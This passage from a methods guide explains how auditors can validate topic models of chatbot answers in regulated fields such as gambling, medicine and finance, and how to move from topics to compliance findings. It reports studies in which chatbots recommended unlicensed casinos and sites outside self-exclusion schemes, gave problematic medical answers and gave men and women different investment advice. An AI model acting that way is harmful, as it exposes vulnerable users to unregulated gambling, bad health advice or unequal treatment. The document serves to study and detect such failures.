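Another remedy is to include the chatbot that wrote each response as a variable in the topic model. Topic models have long used such information, as in *Topic Models Conditioned on Arbitrary Features with Dirichlet-multinomial Regression* (2012). In STM, entering the chatbot as a content covariate lets a topic's words vary by chatbot, so the model is less likely to create a separate topic for each chatbot's habits. A prevalence covariate doesn't have this effect and may even make it easier for topics specific to one chatbot to form.

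However, a content covariate can absorb differences in substance as well as style. If chatbot B recommends an unlicensed site where the others recommend licensed ones, STM may treat the site's brand name as B's way of discussing the same topic. To see the difference, the auditor has to print each topic's words separately for every chatbot. Because STM accepts only one content covariate, an auditor with answers in several languages must also choose between chatbot and language, or combine them into one variable with many categories.

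Thompson and Mimno instead identified the words that tied topics to a source and randomly dropped some of their occurrences. The topics became much less tied to their sources and more stable, and their quality stayed the same or improved. In an audit, though, the words most closely tied to one chatbot could include the names of the products it recommends.

Fan and colleagues applied linear erasure to embeddings. This method makes the smallest change that removes every linear trace of a known label, such as the source or language. They tested it on American bill summaries and newspaper articles that people had sorted into 21 policy areas. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, erasure raised the share of documents that belonged to the main policy area of their cluster from 35% to 51%. With a multilingual model, the nearest match to a Swiss court summary was its German or French counterpart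 18% of the time before erasure and 75% afterwards.

The method needs a label for every document, which an audit has. But it makes the average embedding the same for every chatbot, so if A really does discuss treatment more than B, part of that difference disappears along with the style. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can alter content linked to the source. An auditor can use the adjusted embeddings to find topics that all three chatbots share, but should then check the original responses to measure how often each chatbot discusses them.

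## Checking that a topic means what its label says

If an auditor reports a topic called "licensing" in the gambling corpus, readers will assume that its top words are related in meaning, that its responses are about licensing, and that it includes most of the corpus's responses about licensing. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. The top words "licence, regulator, register" are clearly related, but the topic could still contain many responses about bonuses or miss half of the responses about licences.

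Few studies check all three. *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 789 topic-model studies published up to March 2022. Of those about social rather than methodological questions, 76.7% judged the topics by reading the model's output, and only 22.7% measured error rates, usually against human coding. The share that measured error rates is probably lower across the whole field, because the review covered only papers that mentioned validity or validation.

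### Whether the words share a sense

The word intrusion test introduced earlier checks whether people can spot an intruder among a topic's top words. Hoyle and colleagues explain that the intruder should be improbable in the tested topic but probable in another. Otherwise, people might spot it just because it is obscure. For the licensing topic, the list could be "licence, regulator, deposit, register, permit", with "deposit" as the intruder. Someone guessing would be right one time in five, so if ten people guessed, five or more would be right only about 3% of the time.

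Single words give people little information about a topic. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2022), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, instead asked people to find the odd one out among four sets of four words, with three sets drawn from one topic and one from another. They used topic models of 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. On a model with 100 topics, online workers found the odd set nearly 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The workers did worse with 500 topics, and worst on a model that the researchers had deliberately stopped after one pass. A round of 500 tasks usually took a few hours and cost $25 to $60.

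Spotting an intruder word from an unrelated topic doesn't show whether two similar topics differ. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a test for this called topic word mixing, in which people see a set of words and decide whether it came from one topic or two. The test concentrates on the pairs of topics easiest to confuse. In the gambling corpus, it might mix words from "spending limits" and "payment methods".

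Neither test involves the label. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) added a test that shows workers a topic's label and asks which of four word sets doesn't fit it. This can expose a label that doesn't suit the topic's words, but it still doesn't check the label against the responses.

### How readers turn words into a story

People often label topics from the words alone, and the same words can suggest very different subjects. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to label five topics each and explain their reasoning. They showed people the 25 most probable words for each topic. The 15 topics came from research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and programmers' questions about software design.

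One Senate topic's word list began with "freedom" and "religious" and had "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. A reader who started from the first two words called it "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wasn't sure the words about Cuba belonged. Another started from "cuban", "america", "war" and "freedom", called it "Spanish-American War", and was confused by the words about religion.

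Hingmire and colleagues explain this as anchoring and adjustment. A reader guesses the topic from a few words that stand out, then interprets the remaining words to fit, often without adjusting the guess enough. Familiarity and recent news affect which words stand out. Some readers linked a topic on Russia and Ukraine to the current war, even though they had been told when the speeches were given. An auditor who has just read about illegal casinos could label "licence, offshore, site, bonus" as "promotes unlicensed sites", even if the responses warn people against them.

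The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate how related each topic's words were, on a scale from 1 to 3. The table compares its average ratings for the Senate topics with how much the readers agreed when they scored the same topics on ten statements, such as "This topic is easy to label". On the readers' measure, 1 means full agreement.

| Senate topic | GPT-3.5's rating | Agreement among readers |
|---|---|---|
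| Student loans | 3.0 | 0.96 |
| Women's rights | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Zika and women's health | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| Russia and foreign policy | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Freedom, religion and Cuba | 3.0 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5 gave the highest possible rating to the topic that readers agreed on least. It had to judge only whether the words were related, and words about religion, rights and war are related. A finer, five-point scale didn't help much, because nearly every topic scored about 4. Fifteen topics are too few to rule out a moderate link between the ratings and the readers' views. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, but a single rating per topic from a newer model still wouldn't show whether readers disagreed about what the topic meant.

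Gillings and Jaworska (2025) give a reason to doubt that labels are sound just because two people independently choose the same ones. In *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, they fitted ten topics to company sustainability reports and compared labels from three pairs of labellers. ChatGPT and Claude saw only the word lists, as did a pair of researchers. Another pair of researchers also read up to 100 passages from the reports containing each word.

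| Labellers | Same or nearly the same | Somewhat similar | Quite or completely different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude, words only | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two researchers, words only | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two researchers, words in context | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The pair with the most information agreed with each other least. Each condition had only two people, so this result may partly reflect who they were. Still, people who see the same short list can easily make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is right.

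Reading the documents seems to produce better labels. Ying and colleagues labelled 20 topics after reading 50 posts from each, while research assistants labelled the same topics from word lists alone. Online workers were better at matching posts to labels when they used the labels from Ying and colleagues. One topic's top ten words were all about health care and insurance, such as "affordable", "coverage" and "medicaid". Ying and colleagues called it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights", and the assistants called it "Planned Parenthood". Ying and colleagues point out that a finding that women in Congress talk more about health care would mean something different from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

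For an audit, two people should label each topic separately after reading some of its responses. Hingmire and colleagues suggest publishing a "topic card" that records who interpreted the topic, their purpose and reasoning, and any prompts given to a language model. A regulator could then see why the labellers chose "licensing" over "choosing a safe site".

### Reading a random sample of a topic's responses

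Someone has to read the responses in a topic to check that they match its label. Researchers often read the responses that the model ranks as the best fit, which helps them choose a label but doesn't test it well. The ten best-fitting responses in a topic labelled "licensing" may all be about licences even if half of the rest are not. Reading a random sample from the whole topic avoids this problem.

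The reading should also be blind, because a reader who knows that every response came from the licensing topic will tend to find licensing in them. The auditor can mix 100 responses from the topic with 100 from elsewhere, hide each response's topic and the name of the chatbot, and ask readers whether each response is about licensing. The readers need a written rule for deciding. For example, a response might count if it explains, recommends or warns about checking a licence, but not if it only mentions that casinos have licences. Two readers should code some of the same responses, because if they often disagree, the rule is too vague to test the topic.

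Intrusion tests can also use documents. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) showed people five chat summaries from one topic and one from another. They found the intruder between 93.3% and 97.6% of the time across three sets of topics. This is good evidence that the topics are coherent, although a summary leaves out whatever the summariser treated as unimportant, and a coherent topic can still have the wrong label.

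Such tests are easy when the wrong answers are implausible. In *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025), people matched each comment to one of four topics, three of which the researchers had picked at random. In a gambling audit, random wrong answers for "licensing" might include "horse racing" and "forgotten passwords". Ying and colleagues found that workers were much less accurate when all the labels came from domestic policy than when some came from military and foreign affairs. An auditor should therefore include the most similar topics, such as "choosing a safe site", among the wrong answers.

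### Precision and recall of a licensing topic

Precision is the share of a topic's responses that are about its subject. Recall is the share of all responses about the subject that are in the topic. Suppose the model puts 400 of the 3,000 gambling responses in the licensing topic. A careful reader of the whole corpus would find 500 responses about licensing, 320 of them in the topic. Then

precision = 320 / 400 = 80%

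recall = 320 / 500 = 64%.

The auditor knows the 400 but not the other two numbers. To estimate them, the auditor draws 300 responses at random from the whole corpus and has people code them without seeing the topics. A typical result would be:

| | About licensing | Not about licensing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the licensing topic | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 18 | 242 | 260 |
| Total | 50 | 250 | 300 |

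This gives the same 80% precision and 64% recall, but both estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 50% to 76%, because it is based on only 50 responses. The interval for precision runs from about 65% to 90%. Blind reading of 100 responses from the topic would narrow the precision interval to about 71% to 87%, so both checks are worth doing. These intervals apply to the 3,000 collected responses, not to answers to other questions.

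The 18 missed responses are worth reading closely. Some might say "authorised by the Gambling Commission" without using the word "licence", and others might mention licences in only one paragraph of a long answer. The auditor can fix the first problem by joining terms or changing the embedding model, and the second by splitting responses into sentences.

With LDA, the auditor also has to decide how large a topic's share of a response must be for the response to count as being in the topic. A cut-off of 10% will usually give higher recall and lower precision than one of 30%. The auditor should choose the cut-off on one sample and measure precision and recall on another, because a cut-off chosen to suit one sample will perform better on that sample than on other responses.

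A topic model may detect a topic better in one chatbot's responses than in another's. Overall figures can hide this difference, which can create or reverse a finding. Suppose chatbots A and B each discuss licensing in 160 of their 1,000 responses. A does so in short, direct answers, and the topic model identifies 144 of them (90%). B does so inside long answers, and the topic model identifies 64 (40%). If it also puts 26 unrelated responses from each chatbot in the topic, the topic's measured prevalence is 17% for A and 9% for B. The auditor would report that A discusses licensing almost twice as often as B, although both discuss it equally often. Any comparison between chatbots therefore needs a separate estimate of recall for each, which means coding a larger sample.

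### Testing topics by using them

An auditor can also test whether people can use the topics in their work. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on the steps a researcher would normally follow. A reader looks at 15 top words and seven documents from a topic and writes a label. The reader then scores seven new documents from 1 to 5 by how well they fit that label, and ranks them. According to the model, the new documents range from a very strong match with the topic to almost none. If the topic is good, the reader's ranking should resemble the model's.

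The researchers tested three models with 50 topics each on Wikipedia articles and summaries of American bills. On the Wikipedia articles, LDA's ranking of documents matched the readers' ranking best, followed by a neural topic model and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics, higher-ranked documents tended to fit the readers' labels less well. NPMI coherence didn't predict which topics would match the readers' judgments. BERTopic sometimes left relevant documents out of a topic because it assigns each document to only one cluster, which lowers recall. LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic suited it better, which lowers precision.

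Readers also agreed with one another less about the bills, with agreement on the scores of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The readers weren't experts in legislation. People who know gambling rules would probably be more consistent about the licensing topic than a general online panel.

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, measured what people learned about a collection. They recruited 120 people, who answered questions about either American bills or science fiction stories, first from their own knowledge and then with the help of a topic model. The questions required them to combine information from several documents. Each person used one of four tools:

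- LDA, with topics shown as keywords.
- TopicGPT, with topics written by a language model.
- LLooM, which has a language model extract and summarise key points, then groups them.
- BASS, the researchers' own tool, in which a language model suggests labels, the user accepts or changes them, and a classifier extends them to the other documents.

Answers improved with every tool. The language-model tools had no clear advantage over LDA when answers were scored by their similarity to a reference answer. Human judges comparing pairs of answers preferred those written with language-model tools on the bills, but TopicGPT lost its advantage on the science fiction. The researchers had built that collection around 16 fairly abstract themes, and TopicGPT reduced it to one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. BASS did best on both collections, and its users had to label only about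 50 documents. They accepted 93% of the suggested labels for the bills but 62% for the stories, so human correction mattered more on the specialist text.

The stories were 2,000 summaries written by a language model, so they are only a rough stand-in for specialist documents. But another check in the study suggests why the bills were easier. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name likely topics without showing it any documents, over 95% of its suggestions for the bills were on the official list of topics, while none of its suggestions for the stories matched the planned themes. A gambling auditor could run the same check. If a model lists "licences", "bonuses" and "spending limits" before reading any responses, finding those labels in its results is little evidence that they describe the corpus.

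Readable descriptions can also give a false sense of understanding. After using TopicGPT on the bills, 13% of participants copied its topic descriptions word for word as answers. Some people found documents in the wrong topics, including a Medicaid proposal that LLooM had filed under environmental protection.

### Language models as labellers

*Large Language Models for Thematic Summarization in Qualitative Health Care Research* (Castellanos, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares human and machine readings of 310 LDA topics from an online nurses' forum. Two researchers read the top ten posts in each topic and agreed on a theme, while GPT-3.5 wrote themes and subthemes from sample posts. The paper reports substantial agreement on 247 topics (80%), but some of these don't look like agreement.

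| Result | Topics | Counted as substantial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The themes matched | 95 | Yes |
| The model's subthemes matched the human theme | 101 | Yes |
| The researchers found low coherence and the model's themes diverged | 51 | Yes |
| Reasonable match, but some subthemes differed significantly | 15 | No |
| The model's theme was too broad | 30 | No |
| The model's theme was specific but different | 4 | No |
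| The researchers found low coherence and the model gave a specific theme | 14 | No |

The 51 cases count as agreement if scattered themes are taken to confirm a lack of coherence. But GPT-4 rated the themes as coherent in 49 of the 51. Without those cases, the two readings agreed on 196 topics, or 63%.

Some of GPT-3.5's subthemes came from a single post. It produced the subtheme "Need for better protection and compensation" from one nurse's comment that hazard pay would be nice. In a gambling audit, a model could similarly label a topic of leftover responses "Player protection measures", and a regulator might read this as a finding about the chatbots. The auditor can test for this by giving the model groups of responses drawn at random from different topics, allowing it to answer that a group has no common subject, and counting how often it names a specific one anyway.

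Newer models can better judge whether a document fits a label. In the *ProxAnn* test, the best language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Hoyle and colleagues therefore consider such a model a reasonable substitute for one human reader. However, disagreement among several readers is often what reveals a poor topic, and a single model can't show that disagreement. An auditor could use a model to score thousands of responses, but should still have at least two people code a sample and compare the results.

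### Tying each topic to a quotation

Another safeguard is to require a quotation for each topic, as Feng and colleagues' version of TopicGPT did. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system around this requirement to analyse responses to a European Commission consultation on digital fairness. A language model read 4,322 submissions in short units. It could assign any of seven set topics or propose a new one, and had to copy at least one exact quotation for each topic it assigned. This produced 15,368 topic assignments with 20,951 quotations.

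The system stores each quotation with its paragraph and submission, so a user can click from a topic to the source text. It also records which passages an earlier step filtered out for poor quality before they reached the model. The model generated 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers merged into 224. Users can view the topics before and after merging to check whether two different complaints ended up under one label.

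The researchers compared the quotations with the source paragraphs and found that 99.1% matched and nearly 200 did not. They accepted approximate matches, which is sensible for scanned documents but risky for advice, where a missing "not" reverses the meaning. Chatbot responses are already clean text, so an auditor can require exact matches.

A real quotation can still mislead. The system asks for the shortest passage that supports the topic, so it could quote "you don't need a licence" from a sentence that begins "Some sites falsely claim that". The auditor should therefore show the whole sentence and the one before it. Quotations make precision quicker to check but don't help with recall, because a response about licensing that the model missed has no quotation to inspect. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of topic quality to future work.

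### Whether hand-coding makes the topic model unnecessary

One objection to this checking is that people who have to read responses anyway could code the whole corpus without a topic model. At two minutes each, 3,000 responses would take 100 hours, which is a lot but possible for a regulator. The random sample alone even seems to make the model redundant. Of the 300 coded responses, 50 were about licensing, so the auditor can estimate that 16.7% of the corpus is about licensing, with an interval of about 13% to 21%, and ignore the model's errors.

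If the auditor could have named the subject beforehand, hand-coding a sample may well be a better method than topic modelling. But checking a topic takes only a sample, which needn't grow with the corpus. Three hundred responses would give nearly the same accuracy for a corpus of 30,000 as for a smaller one, whereas coding all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours. In one of the political science articles that Ying and colleagues reviewed, researchers hand-coded 200 documents to find which topics were about the euro crisis.

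Unlike the sample, the model can also suggest subjects that nobody had thought to code. It sorts every response, so a lawyer who wants to read what the chatbots said about licences gets 320 relevant responses instead of the sample's 50. The sample contains only seven or eight responses to each of the 40 questions, too few to show which questions lead to advice about licences.

A sample of 300 is too small for checking rare topics. If only 30 responses in the corpus explain how to get round a self-exclusion scheme, about three will be in the sample, which is too few to estimate recall. A better method is to search the corpus for the scheme's name and related phrases, read every response that the search or the topic model finds, and report the number found as a minimum.

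## From topics to findings about coverage and compliance

A well-checked topic shows which responses are about a subject. A regulator usually also wants to know whether the chatbots mention the information users need (coverage) and whether any answer would break a rule (compliance). Topic models help somewhat with coverage and much less with compliance.

Few researchers have published topic models of chatbots' answers in a regulated domain. McGee and colleagues, who modelled answers to statistics questions, call analyses of such text "comparatively rare" beside tests of accuracy. In health, *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025) used BERTopic to study how language models represent Asian American groups. It treated each sentence as a document and tried 135 combinations of settings for each group, choosing among them by coherence and diversity. Each group therefore had its own topic model,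 so a topic that appears for only one group may partly reflect that model's settings. Similar studies of answers about gambling, investment, medicines, law or elections seem even scarcer, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

### Fifteen models with nearly the same topics

McGee and colleagues found almost the same pattern of topics in all 15 language models. Hypothesis testing, boxplots, histograms and sampling distributions were among the largest topics for nearly every model. But their scores on the 73 multiple-choice questions differed widely. Grok 4.3 did best, with 78.1% right, and Gemini 2.0 did worst, with 54.8%. The researchers fitted a second topic model to the 1,095 multiple-choice responses, with the outcome of each response as a covariate. They found no evidence that topic prevalence varied with outcome, which makes sense because a response can explain confidence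 intervals wrongly and still be about them.

Topics also don't show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 each got 67.1% of the multiple-choice questions right. Gemini 2.5 answered 26.0% wrong and GPT-5 only 9.6%, because GPT-5 more often reached no conclusion (19.2%) or left the answer blank (4.1%). This difference could matter a great deal in a regulated domain, since a user can act on a wrong answer but may look elsewhere after getting none.

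McGee and colleagues interpret the similar topics as a sign that the models organise statistical ideas in the same way. The shared questions could also explain the similarity, because any explanation of a boxplot is likely to mention medians and quartiles. The researchers point out that 18 of the 20 topics drew on more than one question. That suggests most topics weren't copies of single questions, but the 90 questions together could still determine how much each model wrote about each topic. (The paper also puts eight topics in three or four of the exams, but its table shows only five.)

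The comparison relies on a heatmap in which colour shows average prevalence. A reader would notice if one model wrote far more about histograms than the others, but could easily miss a rise from 1% to 3% in a small topic. A gambling auditor looking for a problem in 2% of responses would need the prevalence figures and their uncertainty intervals.

In an earlier study, however, the topics differed between versions of ChatGPT. McGee and Sadler (2025), in *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam*, put 16 questions to three versions, all now out of date, and fitted a separate three-topic LDA model to each version's answers. One of GPT-3.5's topics began "heart, cholesterol, disease" because one question included a table on heart disease that GPT-3.5 couldn't read, so it wrote about the medical evidence instead of doing the statistical test.

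Here a topic helped reveal a failure, although the researchers had to read the answer to explain it. The other differences are hard to interpret because each model had only 16 documents and, as McGee and Sadler note, the topics tended to change slightly between runs.

### Subjects that have no topic

Findings about coverage often concern a subject missing from the list of topics. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, give an example involving casinos. They asked 173 American students for up to four words or impressions of each of five cities, including Las Vegas, and had language models answer as imaginary students. To compare topics, they chose Gemini 2.5 Flash with settings that made its vocabulary about as varied as the students', and fitted a nine-topic STM to each set of answers.

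Three of the students' topics had gambling or casinos in their names, but none of Gemini's did. The researchers checked individual answers and found that some of Gemini's mentioned casinos, but too few to form a topic. An auditor who read only the topic names could wrongly conclude that Gemini never connected the cities it described with casinos. Gemini's prompt, unlike the students', asked for creativity and for positive and negative aspects of each city, which may explain some of the difference in emphasis.

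Lists of common words have the same weakness. De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models*, collected 33,000 texts about climate change, global warming and health misinformation from seven models released in 2024 or earlier. They used one prompt per subject in each of two languages and collected 1,000 texts per model for each prompt. They analysed the texts with networks of linked words and emotion scores, not a topic model.

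They report that the models mention possible solutions to climate change but don't seem to focus on green ones, because words such as "wind", "solar" and "nuclear" were not among the 20 most frequent. But the last word on GPT-3.5's list appeared about 1,300 times in 1,000 texts, so "solar" could have appeared once in every text and still not made the list.

Whether a subject gets its own topic also depends on how broad the topics are. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) ran BERTopic on 2,883 posts and replies by AI agents on the site Moltbook, divided into 3,167 passages. The first run put 2,752 passages (87%) in a single topic about the agents' identity and memory. A second run split that topic into narrower ones, including one about cancer research. Someone who stopped after the first run could have missed that the agents discussed medicine.

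Before reporting that a subject is absent, an auditor should search the corpus for terms related to it and read a random sample of responses to the questions where it would be relevant. If neither check finds the subject, the auditor has good evidence of a gap, regardless of the topic model's output.

### From a topic to a rule

To get from a topic to a finding about compliance, an auditor has to assume that:

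1. the topic matches a subject, such as addiction treatment;
2. its prevalence measures how much a chatbot emphasises that subject;
3. the emphasis, or the lack of it, bears on a rule.

Precision and recall measure how well a topic matches its subject, but even a perfect match can mislead about emphasis. Suppose chatbots A and B each give 1,000 responses of 150 words, and LDA correctly identifies every word about addiction treatment.

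| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that mention treatment | 500 | 100 |
| Words about treatment in each of those responses | 12 | 120 |
| Topic's share of all text | 4% | 8% |

The topic is twice as prevalent in B's text, but A mentions treatment five times as often. Suppose also that ten of the 40 questions come from people who have lost control of their gambling, which gives 250 responses from each chatbot, and that a rule requires each of these responses to mention treatment. A could comply every time, but B would fail at least 150 times, even though B would look more careful on a chart of topic prevalence.

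Rules usually require or forbid a particular statement in a particular situation, and rarely set how much of a text a subject should take up. An average over all responses is therefore little help in checking compliance. An auditor has to know which responses a rule applies to and what statements each one contains.

A topic doesn't show what stance a response takes. In De Duro and colleagues' data, the climate texts from Claude 3 Haiku used "consensus" about 3.1 times per text and "debate" about 2.8 times. Those counts would fit texts that describe a scientific consensus and dismiss the debate, or texts that present the consensus as open to debate. Likewise, a gambling topic can include both warnings about unlicensed sites and recommendations of them.

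Legality can also depend on facts outside the text. A casino may be licensed in only some countries, so the same recommendation could be acceptable for one user but not for another. The two responses would have identical words and embeddings, so no topic model could separate them without information about where each user lives.

Topics also omit the amounts a model recommends. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with prompts written by members of the public and found that it advised men to put more of their savings into diversified share funds than women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts. Both sets of answers could contain the same topics, such as index funds and emergency savings, so a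 list of topics could miss a difference that matters to a regulator concerned with equal treatment.

Topic modelling can hide rare harmful responses even when a topic is accurate and its label is sensible. Suppose 60 gambling responses recommend an unlicensed site. If the minimum cluster size is 100, they can't form their own cluster. They might all fall into a topic called "choosing a site", which contains 100 responses from each of three chatbots. The topic makes up 10% of each chatbot's responses, so comparing its prevalence shows no difference between them. But if all 60 come from chatbot B, then 60% of B's answers about choosing a site recommend an unlicensed one.

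Some researchers have combined topics with a separate sign of quality. *From Apologies to Insights* fitted LDA to ChatGPT responses to software developers that contained the word "apologies", to find tasks that the model handled badly. As a check, the researchers had Claude, a model from another company, choose a topic for each response. They report 77.5% agreement between its choices and the topics from LDA and experts. They found no overlap between the topics of these responses and those of responses without apologies. But apologies are an unreliable sign of error. The search missed wrong answers that contained no apology, and a chatbot may apologise after a user wrongly corrects it.

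Bhandarkar and colleagues instead ranked models within each topic by how often users preferred their answers. A 2023 version of GPT-4 came first for both health advice and finance. Some users may prefer an answer because it ignores a restriction, so this approach would be more useful in an audit if a grader's decision about each response replaced the user's preference. The auditor could then report how often each chatbot broke a given rule within each topic.

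Because the FCA doesn't count a general-purpose chatbot's answers as regulated advice, a poor answer may not break the rules that bind an adviser. An auditor can still compare the answer with those rules. If the answer falls short, the auditor should report that it would have broken the rules if an authorised firm had given it. Whether the chatbot's owner has broken the law is a separate question for lawyers.

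### Audits that start from the rule

In most of the larger audits in regulated domains, researchers avoid these problems by deciding what to check before they read the answers. In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe. Reporters used national-language versions and asked, among other things, for casinos with the biggest bonuses and for sites that didn't require proof of age. In three-quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe.

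The reporters also compared the recommended sites with regulators' records and found that regulators had blacklisted or fined dozens of them for lacking a domestic licence. In Greece, ChatGPT promoted ten casinos when asked for good bonuses and fast payouts, and all ten were on the regulator's blacklist. When the reporters asked for casinos outside Britain's self-exclusion scheme, all seven chatbots recommended sites. Across the whole test, Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators.

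A topic model of the same replies would probably have returned topics about bonuses, payments and identity checks, but it couldn't have produced the three-quarters figure, which depends on licence records. The figure also depends on the prompts, several of which asked for sites that avoid safeguards. The Greek example shows that an ordinary request did lead to an unlicensed site. Readers can't calculate how often this happened because the article doesn't give the number of replies or a rate for each kind of prompt.

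Even with a register, an auditor has to decide what counts as a recommendation. ChatGPT listed casinos outside the British scheme and told players to do their own safety checks. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos that don't check identity, but it described the risks and said it didn't encourage using the sites. OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had provided "factual information and lawful alternatives". An auditor should therefore record separately whether a response names an unlicensed site, whether it recommends the site, and whether it gives a warning. Readers who disagree about how to classify a list with a warning can then recalculate the result.

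Many medical questions cannot be checked against a register, so an audit in *BMJ Open* relied on experts. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five fields in February 2025, which gave 250 answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones.

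According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each field rated the chatbots' answers. They judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%. Answers about vaccines and cancer did best, and answers about nutrition and athletic performance did worst. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions.

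These rates describe chatbots from early 2025, and the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have raised the rates. BMJ Group's count of 29 highly problematic answers out of Grok's 50 probably includes somewhat problematic ones. The whole study found only 49 highly problematic answers, so if 29 were Grok's, the other four chatbots would have averaged five each. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality didn't differ significantly between the chatbots.

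The experts' ratings capture differences that a topic model would miss. An answer explaining why a diet doesn't treat cancer could easily share a topic with one presenting the diet as a reasonable alternative, but only the second would count as problematic. However, the study defines "problematic" by the risk of harm, not by legality. A medicines regulator might care more about whether an answer promotes a prescription drug, which would need its own criterion.

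Choukhmane and colleagues used a simpler method to describe the content of financial advice. They surveyed 1,000 American adults and kept 952 after quality checks. Each participant wrote a description of their finances, a question about spending and a question about investing. GPT-5.2 received all three together and replied in up to 200 words. A program then searched the prompts and answers for keywords in 27 preset categories, such as budgeting, retirement and liquidity (having money that is easy to withdraw).

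The researchers also searched the prompts, so they could separate what users raised from what GPT-5.2 added. The categories ranked similarly in prompts and answers, with a correlation of 0.72. But liquidity appeared in 84% of answers and only 6% of prompts, mainly because GPT-5.2 often recommended an emergency fund. For an audit, this comparison is a better measure of emphasis than prevalence in the answers alone. A gambling auditor could similarly compare how often users and the chatbot mention debt.

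The researchers also counted products and providers:

| Mentioned | Share of prompts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| High-yield savings accounts | 3.5% | 59% |
| Bonds | 10% | 55% |
| US Treasury securities | 1% | 40% |

Vanguard's investment products appeared in 7% of answers, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%. A regulator could use these counts to find answers that may have crossed from information into advice. The counts can't confirm this, because a keyword search treats "consider Bitcoin" and "avoid Bitcoin" alike. The 200-word limit may also have affected the results, since longer answers could include more products or more warnings.

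Choukhmane and colleagues had a second language model apply fixed rules to convert the advice in each answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. An auditor could use the same technique to record the facts a regulatory rule depends on, such as the product named, the amount suggested and any condition attached. People would then have to check a sample of those records against the answers.

### Using a topic map to build a checklist

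These audits check only what their designers chose to look for, and a topic map can help to fill the gaps. The auditor starts with the rules that would apply to a licensed firm, then goes through the topics and asks which rules an answer in each topic could break. For the gambling corpus, part of the result might look like this:

| Topic | What to record for each response | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
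| Choosing a site | Every site named; whether the response recommends it or warns against it | The public register for the user's country |
| Welcome bonuses | Whether the response states the main conditions | The operator's published terms |
| Self-exclusion | Whether the response supports the user's exclusion or undermines it | Two trained readers with a written rule |
| Losing control | Whether the response says where to get help | A keyword search, then reading the responses it misses |

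Some topics will match no rule on the checklist. If a chatbot often explains how to fund a betting account with cryptocurrency, the auditor can show a sample of those responses to a lawyer, who decides whether any rule applies. If one does, the auditor adds it to the checklist and applies it to the whole corpus, because responses in other topics, such as "welcome bonuses", may also mention cryptocurrency.

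Auditors can check some rules more directly without topics. To find unlicensed sites, a program can list every site named in the 3,000 responses, and someone can check each name against the register once. This would find the bad recommendations in every topic, as long as the program recognises the names. The topic map is more useful for breaches that have no fixed vocabulary, such as encouraging someone to chase their losses.

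In those cases, the map can reduce reading time. Suppose 60 responses encourage users to chase losses, and 54 of them belong to three topics with 1,000 responses in total. At two minutes per response, an auditor could find those 54 in about 33 hours by reading the three topics in full, whereas reading the whole corpus would take 100 hours.

The auditor doesn't know about the other six breaches, so the remaining 2,000 responses need a check too. A random sample of 200 would contain none of the six about 53% of the time, so a sample with no breaches doesn't show that there are none. It makes more than about 28 breaches in the 2,000 unlikely, because with 29 or more the chance of an empty sample would be below 5%. The auditor could then report at least 54 breaches and probably no more than about 82, or between 1.8% and 2.7% of the corpus.

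The checklist can contain mistakes. McGee and colleagues reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that two official answers were wrong. In a gambling audit, if all three chatbots recommend a site that the checklist marks as unlicensed, the auditor should check the register again. The operator may hold its licence under a company name that differs from the brand, or may have gained or lost the licence since the auditor collected the responses.
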